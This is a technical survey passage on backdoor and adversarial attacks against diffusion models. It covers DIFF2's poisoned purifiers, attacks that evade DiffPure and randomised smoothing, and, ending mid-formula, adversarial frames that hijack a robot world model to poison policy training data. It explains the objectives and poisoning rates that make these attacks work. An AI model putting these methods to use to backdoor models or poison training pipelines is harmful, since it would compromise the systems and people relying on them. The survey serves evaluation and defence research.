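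Across five combinations of training and recognition datasets, the attack success rate was between 86.8% and 94.7%, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. However, it is unclear how often the classifier actually gave the attacker's label. Wang and colleagues report the same 94.7% when they compare recognition results and when they test defences for image generation. In another test, the rate varies with the sampling method, which should not affect a classifier that only uses features.

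Existing detectors for backdoored diffusion models mostly failed against BadRSSD. One of them, Elijah, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour and then removes the neurons that respond to it. At 5% poisoning, it detected 82% of BadDiffusion cases but only 5% of BadRSSD cases, and its repair step reduced BadRSSD's success rate by one percentage point. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to Elijah searching for a pattern in the pixels, whereas BadRSSD works through the compressed representation.

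## A backdoored diffusion model that guards a classifier: DIFF2

DIFF2 hides a backdoor in a purifier, the diffusion model that cleans images before a classifier sees them, whereas BadRSSD hides one in the features that a classifier learns from. Li, Pang and colleagues introduced DIFF2 in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) and extended the tests in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2025). The poisoned purifier still protects the classifier against ordinary adversarial examples, but not against one pattern that the attacker has chosen.

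### How a purifier protects a classifier

For an incoming image x, t steps of noise and a classifier f, the composed system computes

x̂ = denoise(add noise(x, t)), label = f(x̂)

Li and colleagues used t = 75 out of 1,000 steps. On Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, this gives the image a weight of about 0.97 and the noise a weight of about 0.25. In the standard tests, an adversarial example changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range. The typical noise on a pixel is about four times that, so it masks the attacker's changes but leaves the object recognisable.

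The attacker publishes the purifier but never sees the classifier it protects. BadDiffusion needed a trigger in the starting noise, which the attacker rarely controls. A purifier starts from a submitted image, so the attacker can submit one that contains the trigger.

### Teaching the purifier to keep one pattern

The trigger is a pattern r as large as the image, blended in faintly:

xᵣ = (1 − α) · x + α · r

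By default α is 0.05, so no pixel changes by more than 5% of its range. The attacker first searches for an adversarial pattern that makes a substitute classifier give the wrong label to almost any image. A clean purifier would remove this pattern, so the attacker then fine-tunes the diffusion model to leave the pattern in the images it restores.

The joint objective is to choose the pattern r and the model's weights θ so as to minimise the average of

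L(x; θ) + λ₁ · L(xᵣ; θ) + λ₂ · ℓ(f(xᵣ), y*)

Here L is the usual noise-prediction loss, f is the substitute classifier, and ℓ is small when f gives the attacker's label y*. The first term keeps the purifier working on ordinary images. The second makes it reproduce triggered images with the pattern intact, and the third makes the pattern fool the classifier. The λs set the balance between the terms. Solving for the pattern r and the model parameters θ together is difficult, so Li and colleagues find r first and then train the model with r fixed.

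This design is called symmetric because the model learns to return whatever image it received, with or without the trigger. The backdoor therefore doesn't conflict with the purifier's normal work. The purifier still removes other small changes, because training rewards it for preserving only the trigger.

Li and colleagues also tried an asymmetric design, in which the trigger was a small, harmless patch and the purifier learned to turn images with the patch into adversarial examples. This fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier 87.3% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and training often collapsed. A victim who tested the purifier before using it might well notice the drop in accuracy. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) describes a similar asymmetric attack, in which a backdoored image denoiser adds an adversarial pattern to triggered images. *BadSR* (2025) extends the threat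 to models that enlarge images, whose output misled ordinary classifiers and object detectors.

Using a separate pattern for each image damaged the purifier even more, lowering ordinary accuracy to 47.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns look too much like random noise, so a model that learns to preserve them also learns to leave noise in clean images. They did find leftover noise in the output.

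### Results with a clean and a backdoored purifier

Li and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the classifier gave any wrong label, and a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gave the label the attacker chose. They also tested ordinary adversarial examples made with PGD, a standard method that changes an image in small steps to increase the classifier's error. Each entry gives the result with a clean purifier, then with the backdoored one.

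| Dataset | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% → 81.7% | 10.4% → 78.4% | 89.2% → 89.0% | 86.3% → 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6% → 94.1% | 0.8% → 77.2% | 61.1% → 60.1% | 51.2% → 51.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 37.2% → 70.5% | 18.7% → 62.1% | 75.4% → 75.3% | 42.7% → 41.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the clean purifier removed almost all of the trigger's effect. The classifier got 11.6% of triggered images wrong, compared with 10.8% of ordinary ones. The backdoored purifier let the trigger through, but it scored close to the clean one on ordinary images and PGD examples, so someone who ran only these two checks would have little reason to reject it.

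Without a purifier, the pattern fooled a ResNet-50 classifier 82.1% of the time, about as often as it did with the backdoored purifier. The backdoored purifier therefore offers almost no protection against triggered images, but it does not make the pattern more effective.

The PGD results may overstate how well both purifiers protect the classifier. Accuracy stayed near 90% even when Li and colleagues let PGD make much larger changes, which suggests that PGD was attacking the classifier without accounting for the purifier. *DiffBreak* found that attacks designed for the whole system can defeat a clean purifier too.

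Changing the purifier's settings did not weaken the attack. The untargeted success rate stayed at about 78% when the purifier added from 25 to 125 steps of noise, and it rose to 88.9% when the purifier removed the noise in one step. On larger images, 256 × 256 pictures from ImageNet, the attack had a 74.2% untargeted success rate against ResNet-50.

The trigger pattern must cover most of the image. When it covered only a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time, no more than the ordinary error rate. DIFF2 is therefore best suited to attackers who can edit an image file before submitting it. A sticker on an object would cover too little of the picture, at least with a trigger this faint.

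### Weak transfer to vision transformers

The attacker designs the pattern on a substitute classifier and hopes that it also fools the victim's. A pattern made with ResNet-18 worked between 78% and 79% of the time on three other convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, untargeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time, and targeted attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time, which is about chance with ten classes.

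Even without a purifier, the pattern fooled the vision transformer only 38.7% of the time, so the low success rate comes from a weak pattern, not the purifier. Using three convolutional substitutes instead of one barely helped, raising untargeted success to 38.2%. On ResNet-50, the same change raised it from 78.6% to 81.7%, the figure in the main results.

An attacker who expects the classifier to be a transformer can add a vision transformer to the substitute models, which raised untargeted success to 57.3% and targeted success to 36.5%. Strengthening the trigger also helped. With ResNet-18 as the only substitute, raising α from 0.06 to 0.10 increased untargeted success from 30.4% to 50.7%.

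### Poisoning only the fine-tuning data

DIFF2 can also work by poisoning only the training data. Li and colleagues added triggered images to the data used to fine-tune a clean diffusion model and left the training procedure unchanged.

| Poisoned fine-tuning images | Untargeted success | Accuracy, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

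In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10's training set, 0.3% is 150 images. So few are enough because of the symmetric design. The second term of the objective is the ordinary noise-prediction loss on triggered images, so a victim who trains normally on poisoned data unknowingly carries out that part of the attack. Verifying the original model's checksum would not help such a victim.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

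Some teams want a mathematical guarantee instead of good test results. Randomised smoothing provides one for small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common label. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is random and independent in every pixel, with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. Then the label stays the same for every image closer to x than

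R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If σ is 0.5 and the top two labels get 84% and 16% of the copies, R is about 0.5. A radius of 1.0 would require the top label to get almost 98%.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier most affected by this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even for that classifier, a change of length d reduces the top label's share only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). That share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when there are two classes.

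In practice the defender can't compute p_A exactly and estimates it from thousands of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues set this chance at 0.1%.

The difficulty is that a classifier trained on clear photographs does poorly on noisy ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by putting a public diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. They pick the step at which the diffusion model's noise matches the noise that smoothing requires:

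σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ

For σ = 0.5, that is the step where ᾱₜ = 0.8. A single denoising step gave better accuracy than the usual multi-step process, because each extra step adds fresh noise and the model begins to generate details that were not in the original image. With no further training of either model, the system certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the guarantee remains valid with a denoiser in front of the classifier.

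### Certified accuracy on triggered images

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 images from each dataset with σ = 0.5. Each entry gives the result for the clean denoiser first and the backdoored one second.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
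|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% → 59.8% | 59.8% → 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.3% → 44.2% | 46.7% → 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28.8% → 25.6% | 27.4% → 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 17.3% → 15.4% | 16.6% → 4.7% |

Certified accuracy falls sharply on triggered images, but the reported figures cannot all describe the same smoothed classifier. Every image certified at a radius of 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, so certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius. Yet it rises from 8.7% to 17.4% on triggered CIFAR-10 images and roughly doubles on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger change disrupts the trigger, but certification calculates the radius from the labels of noisy copies and does not change the image by that radius. The figures for the two radii may come from different models or settings, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

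The earlier attack in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) was easier to detect. It used poisoned training data to shrink the certified radius of ordinary test images from one class, so a defender could discover it by certifying some clean images of each class. DIFF2 lowers certified accuracy on clean images by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

### What the certificate still guarantees

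The theorem still holds under DIFF2, because the proof by Cohen and colleagues makes no assumptions about f, which can therefore include a backdoored denoiser. If the system certifies a clean image at a radius of 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same label, even one with the trigger. To change the label, the attack has to move the image further than that.

It easily can. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a trigger with α = 0.05 changes each by at most 0.05, so the greatest possible distance is

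0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77

The actual distance depends on how much the pattern differs from the image. If both had unrelated values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance would be about 1.1, more than twice the certified radius of 0.5. To stay within that radius, the trigger could change a typical pixel by only about 0.009, or a little over 2 of the 255 brightness levels.

Li and colleagues do not state which pixel scale they used. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion models use values from −1 to 1, so their certified radii have to be halved for a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues' clean system certified 48.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, while the best result Carlini and colleagues list for any method is 39.8%. This suggests Li and colleagues did not halve the radius. If so, a radius of 0.5 in their results is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger is even further outside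 it.

A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. Suppose the system labels 95% of the noisy copies of a cat image containing the trigger as "dog". With σ = 0.5, it certifies "dog" at a radius of about 0.82, and the user sees a confident answer with a wide safety margin. The original image can also have a certificate for "cat". The two certified regions cannot overlap, so the distance between the images must be at least the sum of the two radii. For example, both images can have a certified radius of 0.5 if the trigger moves the image by 1.0 or more.

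The backdoor deprives the victim of protection beyond what the theorem guarantees. With a clean denoiser, the system still certified 59.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly at a radius of 0.5 because the denoiser removed the trigger pattern, although the theorem did not require it to get any of them right.

### Clipping, adversarial training and pruning

Li and colleagues tried several defences for the purifier. One was re-projection, which limits how much the purifier can change each pixel of the input. This is meant to stop a malicious purifier from adding an adversarial pattern, but in DIFF2 the pattern is already in the input. With a limit of 8/255, the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples was only 33.4%, because the limit also kept the purifier from removing their adversarial changes. A limit of 16/255 restored that accuracy to 83.9%,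 but the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time.

Adversarial training worked better at first. It trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so the trigger is less likely to fool the classifier even if the purifier doesn't remove it. The attacker then adapted by designing the trigger on an adversarially trained substitute classifier and making the trigger stronger. The CIFAR-10 results show untargeted and targeted attack success before and after this change.

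| Adversarially trained classifier | Untargeted, before → after | Targeted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.7% → 61.7% | 8.0% → 23.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% → 49.5% | 10.0% → 28.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 22.7% → 59.5% | 11.9% → 37.1% |
| Vision transformer | 28.4% → 55.2% | 10.1% → 20.2% |

Before the attacker adapted, the trigger had almost no effect. ResNet-50 misclassified 22.2% of triggered images and 19.8% of ordinary ones. The defence, adversarial training, had reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 89% to 80.2%.

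With adversarial training in place, the adapted attack was far from certain to succeed, especially when the attacker wanted a particular label. It also needed a much more visible trigger. Li and colleagues give the example of an α of 0.2, which can change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels instead of about 13.

Pruning removed the backdoor only by ruining the purifier. Li and colleagues used the full clean dataset to prune the neurons most sensitive to adversarial changes. By the time the attack's targeted success rate fell below 20%, accuracy on ordinary images was under 25%. They attribute this to the attack training both tasks together, so that the same neurons restore ordinary images and preserve the trigger. They also argue that Elijah is unsuited to DIFF2 because it looks for triggers in the starting noise.

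### The entropy test

The most promising defence checks the diffusion model before anyone uses it. The defender takes a set of clean images, adds noise for all 1,000 steps, lets the model generate new images from the result, and classifies them. If the model has learned the trigger, some of the new images may contain it, and the classifier will give many of them the same label. The defender measures how evenly the labels are spread with the entropy

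H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of images with label i. For ten equally common labels H is 2.30, and it falls as a few labels take over.

Li and colleagues support the test with a theorem. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after t steps of noise, and qₜ the distribution of triggered ones. The theorem states that

∂D(pₜ‖qₜ)/∂t ≤ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. As the noise increases, clean and triggered images become harder to distinguish, so a clean image with enough noise can serve as a starting point for generating a triggered one.

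This argument is weaker than it may seem, because noise makes any two sets of images more alike, such as cats and lorries, so the inequality holds for a clean model too. The inequality shows that the model could produce the trigger from a clean starting point but not how often it will, so the case for the test depends on the experiment.

Li and colleagues tested 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, with five runs of 100 images each. Models with a targeted backdoor had clearly lower entropy. In the first version of the study, the scores of models with an untargeted backdoor overlapped heavily with those of clean models, probably because the wrong labels spread over more classes. In the later version, the researchers removed outliers and smoothed the scores with a moving average. A threshold of about 2.2 then separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones.

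Twenty models are too few to establish a reliable error rate, particularly if the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores. The threshold of 2.2 is also close to the score of a perfectly balanced model, which would average about 2.26 with 100 images because a small sample is rarely perfectly even. A clean model could fall below 2.2 if it generates slightly too many dogs or was trained on a dataset with unequal classes.

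The test also works only if the trigger can fool the classifier by itself. In the asymmetric design, the patch is harmless until the purifier acts on it, so generated images with the patch would get their normal labels and the entropy would stay high. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that a defender will struggle to reconstruct the trigger from the generated images if it is an invisible distortion, such as a slight warping of the whole picture. These alternatives make the purifier less accurate, which gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

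## Adversarial examples against an unpoisoned purifier

A purifier can fail even if nobody has tampered with it. DIFF2 relied on a backdoored diffusion model, but an attacker with copies of a clean purifier and the classifier behind it can search for a small change to the image that makes the combined system give a wrong label. Matching model checksums don't prevent this, because the attacker changes only the image.

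### How DiffPure removes a perturbation

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the purifier that much of the later work tests or modifies. DiffPure adds noise to an image to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. The model has learned what ordinary images look like, so it should fill in the lost detail with ordinary texture instead of the attacker's pattern.

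Nie and colleagues argue that more noise hides the perturbation better, using the inequality that the DIFF2 researchers later applied to their entropy test. But noise also destroys information about the object. With high probability, the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x is at most

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with the amount of noise, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With no noise, γ is 0 and the bound is ‖δ‖. Adding noise can only raise the bound, so it explains why too much noise does harm but not why a little noise helps.

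On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from 7.5% to 10% of the way through the schedule lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. It raised robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the system still classifies correctly, from 77.4% to 81.4% against one type of attack. At the 10% level, the noisy image is the sum of the original image, weighted by about 0.95, and noise, weighted by about 0.32. With much more noise, robust accuracy falls too, because the purified image may no longer show the right object.

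DiffPure also did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its robust accuracy was 70.6% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, while the best comparable classifier trained adversarially without extra data reached 65.2%.

### The gradient of the composed system

PGD and similar attacks need a gradient, which tells them how the classifier's loss L would change if each pixel changed slightly. With a purifier in front, the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Let x̂_T be the submitted image x after the purifier has added noise, and let each step compute x̂ₖ₋₁ from x̂ₖ and some fresh noise zₖ. The classifier sees x̂₀. By the chain rule,

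∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂x̂₀ · ∂x̂₀/∂x̂₁ · ∂x̂₁/∂x̂₂ · … · ∂x̂_T₋₁/∂x̂_T · √ᾱ_T

Each factor between the first and the last is a Jacobian, which describes how every pixel value after a step depends on every pixel value before it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries, although the computer can multiply by it without writing it out. The last factor is the weight of the image in the noisy mixture.

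This product is correct for only one draw of the noise. The attacker wants a change that works on most draws, and therefore averages over N of them:

g(x) ≈ (1/N) · Σ (∂L/∂x for noise draw n)

Researchers call this expectation over transformation, or EOT. A typical test uses 20 draws and 100 attack steps, so the purifier runs forwards and backwards 2,000 times per image.

### Why early tests overstated robustness

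Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that DiffPure runs a deep network hundreds of times, which amounts to thousands of layers in a row. Software normally stores the intermediate results of every layer to compute a gradient, so memory use grows with every step and soon exceeds what a graphics card has. The product of so many Jacobians can also shrink towards zero or become enormous, and the random noise makes each gradient estimate unreliable.

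Many researchers therefore used approximations. One of these, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged, which replaces the whole chain of Jacobians with the identity. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but poorly for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean images.

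Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs little memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, note that the method is exact in theory, but that its accuracy in practice depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They instead computed gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps.

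DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, computes gradients through every step of the purifier. It saves only the image after each step and recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass, so memory use stays almost constant. It also adds a loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same noise level, which gives the attack a useful signal before the gradient has passed through the whole chain.

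Saving memory this way did not guarantee correct gradients. *DiffBreak* found errors in earlier code, including noise levels that differed slightly between the forward and backward passes because of rounding. A more serious error affected tests of purifiers with guidance, which steers the denoising with the gradient of a score, such as similarity to the submitted image. An attack must differentiate that gradient again, but common software omits these second derivatives by default.

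Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, show the consequence for purifiers that improve an image by gradient descent. If z is the image, η the step size and G the score to minimise, one step and its Jacobian are

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η∇G(zₖ), ∂zₖ₊₁/∂zₖ = I − η∇²G(zₖ)

Software that treats ∇G as a constant drops the second term. Only the identity I is left, so the attack ignores the purifier just as BPDA does.

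### Original and corrected results

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked DiffPure with exact gradients. They then purified each finished adversarial example 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs so that the result would not depend on a single random draw.

The table compares robust accuracies from attacks with approximate or incomplete gradients with those from the later tests.

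| Purifier | Images | Earlier result | Corrected result | Source of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 46.9% | Kang and colleagues |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 42.8% | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 40.9% | 28.1% | Kang and colleagues |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 40.9% | 22% | Du and colleagues |
| GDMP (guided) | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
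| MimicDiffusion (guided) | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 25.8% | *DiffBreak* |
| CLIPure, diffusion version | CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 0% | Wesego and Rooshenas |

DiffPure had seemed about 5 percentage points better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but in the corrected tests it was roughly 20 points worse. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance. It had the largest drop among the guided purifiers because the earlier tests had missed that guidance.

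Some errors made the attacks look stronger than they were. When Du and colleagues purified each of DiffAttack's adversarial examples 50 times, robust accuracy was 61.6%, not the published 46.9%. They suggest that counting an attack as successful once it succeeds by chance can exaggerate its strength. Their own attack still reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 42.8% under the stricter check, so the evidence that DiffPure is vulnerable does not depend on DiffAttack's figure.

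Robust accuracy is also a noisy measurement when each image is purified only once. In three runs of the same attack on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 purifications per image, the figures were 55%, 57% and 58%.

Randomness seems to account for much of DiffPure's measured robustness. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. This test does not show whether the noise protected the classifier or only made the gradient harder to estimate.

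### Repeated attempts and majority voting

A purifier draws new noise each time, so the same image can get the right label once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose a random purification of an adversarial image fails with probability 0.2. A test with one purification would usually count the image as safe. But if the attacker can submit it ten times, and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

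1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) warns that tests that purify each input only once underestimate this risk. How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the application. A login system might block someone after ten failures, but *DiffBreak* notes that a spam or phishing filter with no memory of earlier submissions lets a sender retry indefinitely.

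The defender can instead purify each submission several times and use the most common label. With eleven purifications, each with a failure probability of 0.2, the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten submissions succeeds then falls from 0.89 to about 0.11. But voting increases errors when each purification is more likely to fail than succeed. If the attacker raises the failure probability of each purification to 0.6, a vote of eleven is wrong about 75% of the time.

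*DiffBreak* measured both situations for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. When one failure in ten purifications counted as a successful attack, robust accuracy was 17.2%. With majority voting over the ten purifications, robust accuracy was 39.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.1% to 91.0%. For the guided purifier GDMP, robust accuracy was 7.0% in the first situation and 16.8% with majority voting.

Changes that vary smoothly across the image defeated majority voting. PGD can change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and the purifier's noise easily masks the resulting fine pattern. The smooth attack in *DiffBreak* passes the changed image through filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and adjusts the filters to fool the whole system. Robust accuracy with voting was between 0% and 3.1% in ten tests on DiffPure and GDMP. This agrees with the poisoning experiments of Lu and colleagues,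 in which broad stripes passed through a diffusion model better than fine textures.

The smooth attack limits a computed score of how different two images look and sets no fixed limit per pixel, so its results are not directly comparable with those for changes of up to 8/255. The researchers took the limit from earlier work and did not run a new study with human viewers.

A certificate from randomised smoothing holds whether or not anyone can compute a good gradient, so it does not have the same measurement problem. But a smooth change can lie outside the certified radius and still be hard to see.

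### Newer purifiers

Defenders have also redesigned the purifier. *Purify++* (2023) replaced the usual noise process with one that adds noise without scaling down the image's pixel values, and found that robustness on handwritten digits then depended much less on the amount of noise.

TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, adjusts the submitted image by optimisation. At each step, it denoises one copy with heavy noise, which gives a coarse image u_c, and one with light noise, which gives a finer image u_f. It then moves the submitted image towards

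u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

The coarse image should contain less of the attacker's pattern, while the fine one preserves more of the object. The parameter γ sets how much of the difference to add back, and a value around 1.5 worked best against PGD on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

TARO's robust accuracy was 88.3% when the attack approximated the gradient, but 71.1% when AutoAttack differentiated through the complete purifier. Adding a second model, trained to recognise adversarial changes, raised accuracy against AutoAttack to 87.5%. This version also had 90.1% robust accuracy against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*.

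These are the best recent results, but they come from the designers' own tests on only 128 and 64 images. AutoAttack may also be too weak to test a randomized purifier. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% against AutoAttack but 46.8% against PGD with averaging. The added model depends on the adversarial examples in its training data.

Evaluation remains uneven in other recent work. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) relies on BPDA with averaging because exact gradients would take too much computation. For text, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that nobody has published a successful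 adaptive attack on the two main diffusion purifiers. This is weak evidence that they are secure, because image purifiers also seemed more robust before they were tested with stronger attacks.

Purification can still help against an attacker who does not know about it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers for an AI agent that chooses products from pictures of shop pages. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, and could make visible changes to one product photo. With a diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85% of 60 attacked pages. With simple methods such as compression or added noise, it chose correctly on at most 40%, counting only methods that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. Anyone who deploys a standard purifier because of this result is relying on the attacker not finding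 out about it.

### Cost per input

Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. Later work has reduced the number of denoising steps. In the shop test by Lin and colleagues, purifying a page once took 45.6 seconds with 200 steps and 1.05 seconds with four, and both versions reduced clean accuracy by 3 percentage points. The agent combined four purifications for each decision, which would take about three minutes with 200 steps or four seconds with four steps if they ran one after another.

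*ADBM* (2024) found that using fewer sampling steps considerably reduced DiffPure's clean and robust accuracy with standard random sampling, but hardly affected its robustness with the faster DDIM method.

Small images take much less time to purify. TARO took 1.38 seconds to purify a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images with five optimisation steps on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about a hundredth of a second per image. Most of its CIFAR-10 robustness tests used 20 steps and averaged over 20 purifications, which would multiply the time by about 80.

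Shrinking a large image to save time can remove details the downstream model needs. When Lin and colleagues reduced photographs containing text to 256 × 256 pixels before purification, the model's accuracy at answering questions about them fell by 35.7 percentage points, even without an attack. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution reduced the loss to 4 points, but that result came from combining 20 purifications of each photograph.

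## Robot policies poisoned through the inputs of a world model

An adversarial example usually causes one wrong answer, but it can do lasting damage if the model it fools produces training data, because another model then learns from the mistake. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) made faint changes to frames from safe-looking robot videos so that a world model given those frames would produce harmful training data for robots. Unlike an attacker who plants a backdoor in the world model, they did not change its weights.

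### How world models entered robot learning

Robots often learn from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while it records camera images and movements. Collecting enough recordings takes a long time, and world models can reduce the number needed.

A text-conditioned world model receives a starting frame and a written instruction, and generates a video of the robot following the instruction. The video contains no motor commands, so a second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates the actions from pairs of frames. A policy then learns to copy those actions. The policy is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction.

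An action-conditioned world model takes an action as input instead of an instruction, so it can replace a simulator in reinforcement learning, where a policy tries actions and learns from rewards.

GR00T-Dreams is a text-conditioned pipeline from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* describes five steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a Cosmos world model on a limited set of recordings of one task in one place.
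2. They give it a starting image and new instructions, and it generates a large number of videos.
3. Another model, Cosmos Reason, filters out failed or flawed attempts.
4. An inverse dynamics model estimates the robot's actions in the remaining videos.
5. The policy trains on these videos and actions, with or without real recordings.

NVIDIA used the pipeline to generate training data for its robot model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and estimates that collecting the data manually would have taken almost three months. A version of the recipe that NVIDIA publishes for developers uses Cosmos-Predict 2.5, the model that Rathbun and colleagues attacked.

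World models are less established as replacements for simulators. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on its newer world model of the same name, lists synthetic data as a near-term use and complete training environments as a long-term one. In November, Joshi's *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026) announced versions for interactive simulation. Ordinary physics simulators remain important, and Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's software trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel. A policy trained only in such a simulator would not be exposed to attacks through a world model's inputs.

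### What the attacker controls

The attacker sells or uploads recordings of a robot doing a safe task correctly, after changing only the video frames. The danger appears only when a user gives those frames to a world model. Ordinary poisoning would put dangerous movements into the recordings themselves, where a careful user might notice them.

The attacker needs full access to that world model to compute how each pixel affects its predictions. This is realistic for Cosmos, which anyone can download, but less so if the buyer first fine-tunes the model on private recordings, as in GR00T-Dreams. Rathbun and colleagues report no test on a version of the model that the attacker had not seen.

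Rathbun and colleagues also deliberately allowed the changes to be fairly large, because research on attacking world models is new. They expect later methods to make changes that are harder to see.

One altered frame could contaminate many training examples, because a pipeline such as GR00T-Dreams generates many videos from a single image. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a world model can amplify poison in this way.

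### Visual prompt hijacking

In visual prompt hijacking, an altered starting frame overrides the buyer's instruction. The buyer might ask for a video of the robot putting a toy train in a gift box, but get a video of it putting a bomb in the box.

At each denoising step, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 predicts the direction in which to change the noisy video. The prediction depends on both the starting frame and the instruction, so a change in the frame can imitate a change in the instruction. The attacker uses PGD to search for a small change δ to the frame x that minimises the average of

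‖v_buyer(x + δ) − v_attacker‖²

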